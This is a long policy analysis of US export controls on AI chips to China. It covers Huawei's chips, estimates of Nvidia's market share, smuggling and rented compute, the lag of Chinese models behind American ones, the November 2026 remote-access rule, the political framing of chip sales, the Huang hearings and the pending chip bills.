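During training, one slow link or faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. When a company runs a finished model, it can divide users' questions among many smaller groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects only some users. Weaker chips and immature software therefore cause fewer problems when running a model than when training one.

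Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips also suit different stages of running a model. The first stage, processing the user's question, takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory bandwidth, and Huawei designed the 950PR for it. The second stage, generating the answer piece by piece, requires fetching the model's weights from memory again for each piece. The 950DT is better at this because its memory is faster.

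DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent its own engineers, which shows how much software matters. DeepSeek plans to try again. Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest strategic bets, and that he expected Huawei to deliver suitable chips between late 2026 and early 2027, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. If that effort produces a leading Chinese model, the argument that China needs Nvidia for training will be much weaker.

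### Nvidia's share: 55% or zero?

Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95% to zero, while Hutong Research says it was 55% in 2025. The figures cover different periods. Hutong's matches a count for the whole of 2025, in which 2.2 million of the 4 million chips China received were Nvidia's, including the H20s sold before the April restriction. Huang was describing Nvidia's position after its authorised sales had stopped.

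Other estimates use different measures as well as different dates.

| Period | Nvidia's share | Estimate by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 55% | Hutong Research | China's AI chip market |
| 2025 | 40% | Bernstein | China's AI chip market |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC, a market research firm | Data-centre chips shipped |
| 2026 | 8% | Bernstein | Value of authorised sales |

IDC's figure is the hardest to reconcile with Huang's. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, but Tom's Hardware says Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in that period. IDC may have included smuggled chips, older stock or weaker cards that need no licence.

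Chinese chipmakers' market share can also rise without their selling more chips. If Nvidia and AMD had sold nothing in 2025 and Chinese companies had sold the same 1.65 million chips, the Chinese share would have risen from 41% to 100%, but China would have had about 60% fewer new chips. Chinese output is growing, however, with about 1.3 million chips shipped in the first half of 2026. Bernstein estimates that Huawei alone has half of the market by value, but expects all Chinese makers together to meet only 39% of demand in 2026, according to 莊, in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*. Bernstein expects supply to exceed demand by 2028.

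### Few signs of sales abroad

The last step of the backfire argument, in which Chinese chips take foreign customers from Nvidia, has barely begun. Huawei says it wants to "offer the world a new option", and it is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. It has not announced any large deliveries to those markets.

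In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. By his estimate, which is lower than Epoch AI's, the 35,000 Nvidia chips in a planned American sale to the United Arab Emirates had half the processing power of all the AI chips that Huawei made in China that year.

Huawei could still export a few thousand chips to start building a presence abroad, even if that left fewer for Chinese buyers, and the Chinese government supports its efforts to sell overseas. Large exports would make Chinese developers, who are already waiting for chips, wait longer, but would become much easier if Bernstein is right about a surplus in 2028.

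## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese developers have much more computing power than Huawei and its domestic rivals can supply, because they also import some chips legally, buy smuggled ones and rent others abroad. Low output at Chinese factories therefore does not show that the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Whether they have depends on how much computing power Chinese companies have from all sources, how good their models are, and how many users they can serve. A company with few chips might build an excellent model and then have to turn customers away.

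### Where the compute comes from

The Institute for Progress (IFP) adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. It puts the total for 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* gives IFP's shares for remote access and smuggling. If they apply to the same total, the breakdown is roughly this:

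| Source | Share | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to foreign data centres | 24% | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 22% | 1.0 million |
| Chinese-made chips and legal imports | 54% | 2.5 million |

Hutong Research puts the share from foreign data centres at about 30%. This is higher than IFP's estimate, possibly because Hutong doesn't count smuggled chips. Excluding them would raise IFP's share to 31% (24 ÷ 78). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts remote access at about a fifth. ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third in April, but lowered the figure after building a new model of Chinese compute.

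Chinese officials put the country's total computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) Such totals count simpler calculations than supercomputer rankings do. An earlier Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 by the supercomputer standard, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

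If the official figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. That is close to the 2.5 million that IFP's shares leave for Chinese chips and legal imports, the chips an official count would most likely include. The match may be a coincidence because the official figure's number format is uncertain.

In the spring of 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts estimated the total separately and compared results only afterwards. One counted chips and got 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The other, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the work that Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million. He calculated that this work needs at least 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment:

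558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

A rate of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. He considers both rates possible, so the two analysts' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because training a leading model takes thousands of good chips in one place. When ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share rises to a third of Chinese compute, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic was using roughly that much at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

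### Estimating the smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China had legally imported. Epoch's figures imply that China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by then, so smuggled chips were 35% of the combined total on the central estimate, with a range of about 20% to 57%.

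Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but a million at 10%. Epoch's central guess of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

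Epoch's other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, using reporters' interviews with sellers. This gave about 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the method based on allegations.

The two results overlap, but they draw on some of the same cases. Epoch's work on dealers also uses a CNAS study, which estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 started from the same study. The three groups' similar numbers are therefore based on less independent evidence than they appear to be. Nearly 90% of Epoch's list of allegations also comes from just two cases, involving servers from the American company Supermicro and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres.

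Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that IFP assumed smugglers would take 4% of planned American production in 2026, or 276,000 chips. IFP counts production in B300 equivalents, so the smuggled chips would equal about 940,000 H100s in total processing performance. That would exceed Epoch's central estimate of the amount smuggled in all previous years combined. But the 4% is an assumption, and enforcement can change how many chips are smuggled. After Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

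### How far ahead the United States is in compute

Leading American AI developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes this figure from IFP. AI Frontiers earlier estimated a gap of nine to twelve times, which may be lower because it compared the two countries as a whole.

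China trails the United States by much less in data-centre capacity than in good chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Many data centres run ordinary servers, and Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so China mainly lacks good chips to put in its data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, one of Huawei's main sites, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

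The gap in new supply is even wider. Georgia Adamson of IFP calculated that without American exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have gained 31 times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2026, Expansión reports. This advantage is partly financial, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

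### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. If a Chinese model released in July matches the score of an American model released in January, China is six months behind. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

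Other estimates compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so this is a rough substitute for comparing the countries. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, found in July 2026 that open models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, got a similar result by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models and described its report as partly advocacy.

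| Estimate by | Lag in months | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 on average | Chinese and American models since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 4 on average | Open and closed models since January 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4–7 | Leading Chinese open models and closed models |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 | Open and closed models, by length of task |
| Håvard Tveit Ihle, before June 2026 | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Chinese and American models |

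Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on published questions, perhaps unintentionally. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that an American government study in May found a gap similar to his private-test result. A model can also be strong in one field and weak in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on a popular coding leaderboard in July, but a joint American and British assessment found it significantly worse than the newest American models at cyber tasks (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

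Release dates also understate the gap, because American developers often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A gap of six to nine months therefore seems more realistic than four.

The gap between Chinese and American models may have widened in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In September, Mozilla found a gap of three points between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one scored 65. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which accounts for some of the increase.

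### Why sixteen times the compute buys only months

If American developers have 16 times the compute, it may seem odd that they are only half a year ahead. Part of the explanation is that each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. From past progress, IFP estimated that a 16-fold advantage should be worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months:

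13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling

On that basis, if the American compute advantage fell from 16:1 to 8:1, China would gain only about three months. A policy could therefore halve China's compute and make little visible difference when Chinese and American models are compared.

Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, half the gap that the difference in compute predicts. IFP attributes the shortfall to distillation from American models. Six and a half months equals two doublings of compute, so distillation would be worth as much to China as having four times its present number of chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

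There is good evidence that distillation can work. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. There is much less evidence about how much a leading developer gains from it. IFP's calculation also makes little allowance for other causes. If Chinese developers get more out of each chip, or learn of American methods from published papers and gossip, then distillation explains less than half the gap.

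Estimates of the scale of the copying come mainly from the companies that complain about it. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also saves compute directly, because American data centres produce the examples.

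Scarcity has probably made Chinese developers use compute more carefully. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards efficient methods after the 2022 controls. Brookings describes the use of shorter, less precise numbers as much more central to Chinese research than to American research. Moonshot, for example, built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers. But American developers can read about and use these methods too. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

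The controls also never cut Chinese developers off from good chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says the United States repeatedly acted too late, and argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Suppose America has 1,000 chips, China has 100, and a leading model takes 50. Building the model would use only a twentieth of America's chips but half of China's, leaving China few for experiments and users. The two countries could release their models at nearly the same time even though the shortage was hurting every other Chinese project.

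The controls could therefore be working even if the gap is small, and a large gap would not prove that they are. Chinese models might fall behind simply because Chinese companies have less money, or because American companies stopped the copying. Talent could also widen or narrow the gap. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work. If more of China's best researchers moved to California, Chinese models might get worse without any change in chip policy.

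### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

Both sides have cited DeepSeek as evidence. It released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a version that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 rivalled the best American models. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many people, including Huang, said the export controls had failed.

Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's claim that training V3 had cost about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The claim is plausible for the final training run, which used 2.79 million hours of chip time. At DeepSeek's notional rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At the H200's later price of $27,000, a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $55 million.

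Amodei answered at the time that V3 was roughly on trend, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. If so, a cheap model at the end of 2024 would be less surprising than a comparison with older American models suggests. DeepSeek did contribute new methods, including one that sharply reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Epoch AI describes the company as close behind OpenAI on at least some tests, with a fraction of the training compute.

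V3 and R1 are a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek trained both on H800s, chips with slower links that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's talented engineers worked around the slow links, so a mild restriction did not stop them, but this is little evidence of what a strict one would do. DeepSeek's later failure to complete a training run on Huawei's chips is better evidence of what happens when a Chinese developer has to manage without Nvidia.

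DeepSeek was also an exception. Expansión reports that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Like DeepSeek, the rest of the industry still depended on American hardware.

### Serving the models

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscribers while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. American companies are also short of computing power. Amazon has said it won't have enough to meet its cloud customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, 80,000 Hours reports.

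ByteDance's Doubao, the largest Chinese AI service, still has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. ChatGPT has more than twice that many every week. User numbers are a poor measure of compute, however, because a short chat uses far less of it than an AI agent that spends hours writing software. Business use may be a better measure. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use AI models through paid connections at about 40% of the American level, though it calls this a guess because neither country's developers disclose much.

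How widely an open model can be used depends only partly on its developer's supply of chips. An American cloud company can download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run it on its own Nvidia hardware, so Moonshot can gain users abroad without using any Chinese compute, and the controls can do very little to prevent this. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most-used models in August were Chinese.

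When other companies run Moonshot's model, Moonshot earns less because they collect much of the fee. The newest open models are also too large for most people to run themselves. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 accelerators. The chip shortage therefore probably limits Chinese developers' income and domestic services more than it limits the spread of their models.

### First effects of the November 2026 rule

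Chinese companies and their suppliers reacted to the remote-access rule within days. So far, they have mostly announced plans or issued warnings.

| Company | Reported effect | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A future Hunyuan model could take longer | Company statement |
| Alibaba | It could reduce its long-term target for data centres | Company statement |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.5, due in November, had not appeared and could slip to early 2027 or later | Reuters report, partly a forecast |
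| Moonshot | It gave up a $150 million data-centre lease in Indonesia | Report by The Information |
| ByteDance | Bankers paused a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve it | Press report |

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He had reason to lower expectations, but executives do not usually volunteer that their next product may be late. The Zhipu delay is harder to interpret, because AI developers often miss release dates for technical reasons.

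Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia's distributors are refusing to sell to companies that rent any compute to Chinese customers, even below the threshold. At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia, The Straits Times reports, and data centres there now have spare capacity. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, notes that TSMC and Samsung have also begun to pause shipments of chips designed by ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi.

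The rule will probably do more to stop growth than to take away what Chinese companies already use. IFP had expected their rented compute to rise from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule eliminated all of it and nothing replaced it, China's total in 2027 would be 6 million instead of 8.8 million. That would still be 30% more than in 2026, but without the rule the total would have nearly doubled.

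ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, each 10% of rented compute that the rule blocks will have delayed China by a little over a month in reaching a given amount of compute. Blocking about half would delay it by roughly six months. China's models would fall behind by less. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing 2.8 million out of 8.8 million would add just under two months to the gap. That is the average for the whole industry. A company that did all its training in Malaysia would lose much more. Benjamin Ho of Maybank expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from larger Chinese rivals.

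These forecasts assume that BIS enforces the rule. The rule exempts recommender systems, which could be a large gap. Most of the known overseas compute is in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the company that runs the two biggest data centres there gets 69% of its revenue from a firm with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that firm is probably ByteDance, which could claim that much of its computing goes into ranking videos. But BIS has already declined to act on applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled the rented supply.

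Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. If it does, the chip rule may not be the cause. American developers began blocking distillation more effectively in the same season, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. ByteDance may offer the best chance to distinguish the two causes. It depends heavily on rented chips, but its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If the ban holds and ByteDance's models still fall further behind, the loss of rented chips would be the more likely reason.

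## How politicians and companies frame chip exports

The evidence on whether the controls work is uncertain enough that both supporters and opponents can cite it. Few members of Congress follow factory yields or model scores, so their decisions may depend partly on how companies and colleagues describe the choice.

Framing means presenting a choice so that one consideration stands out. If a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, opponents can emphasise the cost by calling the charge a tax on commuters, and supporters can emphasise health by calling it a clean-air measure. Both descriptions may be accurate.

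Securitisation is a stronger form of framing, in which a speaker presents something as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. Scholars in Copenhagen developed the idea in the 1990s and stressed that it works only if the audience accepts the threat. American steel tariffs are an example. Congress normally sets tariffs, but a 1962 law lets the president impose them alone if imports threaten national security. In 2018 President Trump used that law to put a 25% tariff on steel, even from allies such as Canada, although the Defense Department said the armed forces needed only about 3% of American output. A threat framed this way can still be real, and AI chips do have military uses.

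### Selling for the sake of security

The best-known advocates of chip sales say selling chips makes the United States safer, though commentators often describe the dispute as free markets against national security. In *‘I take full responsibility’*, his written statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang used the words "national security" eight times and never mentioned free trade or free markets.

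He argued that the United States made a mistake with 5G networks and should not repeat it by letting China lead in AI infrastructure. He said that if other countries build their AI on American chips, Washington will have more say over who gets the most advanced technology. He also accepts security limits on sales, so he and his opponents mainly disagree about what security requires.

Two days later, Huang left most of this out of his text for the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He still says the United States benefits when the world's AI runs on American technology, but he no longer mentions 5G or Huawei. The Senate text is shorter, so he may just have been saving time. He may also have thought that senators investigating chip smuggling to China would not welcome an argument for selling chips there.

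Sacks, the White House AI adviser, has also made a strategic argument. In January 2026 he opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill to restrict chip exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that he shared a post saying the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and added, "Correct." The post also claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill. Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor and the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that he was supporting Trump's existing limits. The argument among Republicans was therefore partly about loyalty to the president.

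Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a more cautious defence when he testified to Mast's committee in July 2026. He said that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. He was offering reassurance about the risk of sales, not claiming that they bring a benefit. He also said he did not want to replace the AI Diffusion Rule because the rule would have stymied AI around the world, which is closer to a commercial argument.

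People can use the race with China to support almost any AI policy. One politician may want to win the race by selling chips, another by withholding them and a third by cutting regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how American officials and AI companies use the race to argue against safety rules at home. OpenAI, for example, warned the government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

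### Profit against patriotism

Opponents of sales often accuse Nvidia of putting profit before country. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang on 3 December 2026 that "profit will never come before patriotism" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). He also said the race was "not simply about market share", nearly the opposite of what Krishnan, Sacks's colleague, had said a year earlier. When Commerce restricted remote access in November, Moolenaar said that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

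Mast's case for his bill is a clear example of securitisation. According to Roll Call, he said Huang could sell as many chips as he liked to anyone if they were only for Xbox games. "But this is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions," he said, arguing that the chips would decide the future of warfare. He therefore wanted Congress to oversee chip exports much as it oversees sales of military equipment. Mast accepts free trade as the normal rule and argues that AI chips are an exception.

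Other critics attack Huang personally. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called him an "arms merchant" in December 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The same week Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said Huang had "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost" and wanted even more.

Huang's wealth does not affect whether a ban would help Huawei, and some of his opponents also stand to gain. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them first claim on chips that their Chinese rivals wanted. Scott also spoke favorably of business in the same speech, saying that innovators in a free market were lifting up American communities.

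### The case from markets

Trade associations and free-market economists argue against tight controls on commercial grounds, saying that income from legal sales pays for research. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, also includes this argument. The evidence for it is mixed. New York Fed researchers found that American suppliers lost revenue when Washington added their Chinese customers to export control lists, but did not significantly cut capital investment.

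Complying with export controls also costs money, and the burden can be heaviest on small companies. If a chipmaker had to spend $20 million on a system to track its exports, a start-up with $100 million in annual sales would spend a fifth of its annual revenue, while Nvidia would hardly notice the expense. A rule that Nvidia dislikes could still protect it from new competitors.

Libertarians add that security is a convenient excuse for protecting favoured companies, because few politicians want to vote against security. Their usual example is the steel tariffs, and the GAIN AI Act may be another. In December 2025 Senator Warren, one of the Act's main supporters, wanted Huang to explain why Nvidia would favour Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed chips, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Her complaint is mainly about who gets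 scarce chips. If an H200 in China is a danger to the United States, it is just as dangerous when no American company wants to buy it, but the Act would have allowed the export in that case.

The market case has a gap too, because it tends to leave out the security externality, the defence costs that neither Nvidia nor its customer pays. Industry groups also sometimes present a commercial objection as a technical one. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported chips, and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).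 Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. But on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang testified, it said it would require many foreign customers that rent out its chips to use tracking software, which makes the technical objection hard to maintain.

### What the 25% charge does to both arguments

When Trump allowed H200 sales, he stressed that 25% would go to the United States. The charge is legally an import tariff, but he presented it as the country's share of the deal. Critics of the sales can object that a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip safe if it is dangerous in Chinese hands. Free-trade supporters can object that the government is charging companies for permission to do business.

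An economist might defend the charge as a way to make the seller pay for the harm its exports do to national security, much as a pollution tax makes a factory pay for dirty air. Officials would then need to base the rate on an estimate of that harm, but the rates look negotiated. Washington asked for 15% on the H20 and 25% on the H200, though the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

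The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. An H200 costs about $27,000, so the charge would bring in about $6,750 per chip. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. If Beijing had let them all in and each had cost as much as an H200, the government could have collected about $6 billion. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kessler in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. Trump has also used the controls to raise money, which fits neither the security argument nor the free-market one.

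### Beijing's version

The Chinese government frames the restrictions as a trade issue more readily than Huang does. On 17 November 2026, its commerce ministry said the new American limits on remote access interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global supply chains, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. This argument suits an audience in Malaysia or Singapore, where data centres stand to lose Chinese customers.

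But Beijing itself raises security concerns about chips coming into China. It questioned whether the H20 had back doors, and it has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. So each government defends its own restrictions on security grounds and calls the other's an attack on commerce.

Global Times also quotes Chinese analysts who say American restrictions will speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Huang makes the same argument, and some of his critics find the overlap suspicious. But Beijing would have reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, because it wants Washington to think the controls are futile.

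### From the GAIN AI Act to the hearings

Nvidia was winning in Congress in early December 2025. On 3 December, Huang met Trump and then the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota called the meeting "a very healthy discussion". Bloomberg reported the same day that Congress planned to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. Trump announced the H200 sales five days later, and most Republicans stayed quiet, according to The Business Times.

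Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. According to KIOS, American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that month that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was one and gave her no confidential information. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

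Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump had lobbied for his return. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. On 1 December, House leaders questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. The Business Times says he conceded that some Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Meeks, who was in the room, said Huang accepted that American AI chips had reached China illegally without specifically saying they were Nvidia's. The committees plan to release a transcript.

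Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Asked whether he thought Huang had wanted him to engage with the US government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority chose what to include from the interview, so the document may leave out answers that helped Nvidia.

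At the public Senate hearing on 3 December, Warren accused Huang of lying about chip smuggling. She quoted a November 2025 interview in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also reminded senators several times that Nvidia began as a video game company. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about smuggling, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR the company is not considered a target.

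| | December 2025 | November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson and John Thune, Republican leaders in the House and Senate | Largely quiet about H200 sales | Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions; Thune called new limits highly probable |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | Asked why Nvidia favoured Chinese manufacturers over American companies | Accused Huang of risking national security for profit |
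| John Kennedy, Republican | Said Huang was not an "objective, credible source" on chip sales | Said Huang must have known he was a prime target for Chinese spies |
| Donald Trump | Allowed H200 sales | Defended Huang; still opposed selling Blackwell chips |

Democratic leaders also want tighter limits. In *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Kasanmascheff (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries called for export controls in the final defence bill and Chuck Schumer cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason to act. The clearest change since 2025 is among Republican leaders. Warren and Kennedy already distrusted Huang before the scandal, though Warren now talks more about security and less about American companies waiting for chips.

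### What the two chip bills would do

Mast's House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which differs from the Senate version, sets two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a licence, and nobody could export chips above the higher one to China. Commerce would have to give congressional committees 30 days' notice before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them by joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Congress has the same power over arms exports and has never used it to stop a sale.

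Senator Banks wrote the Senate version. According to his July announcement, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the bill would extend Trump's ban on selling the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Commerce could still license weaker chips if it certified to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. Banks's summary does not mention a power to block individual licences. He describes the bill as writing Trump's policy into law, and it could still allow H200 sales.

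The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported AI chips. Companies might do this with inspections, signed declarations or signals from the chips. One possible method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a computer in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. The bill would also make companies tell the government if they suspected a chip had reached a banned user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

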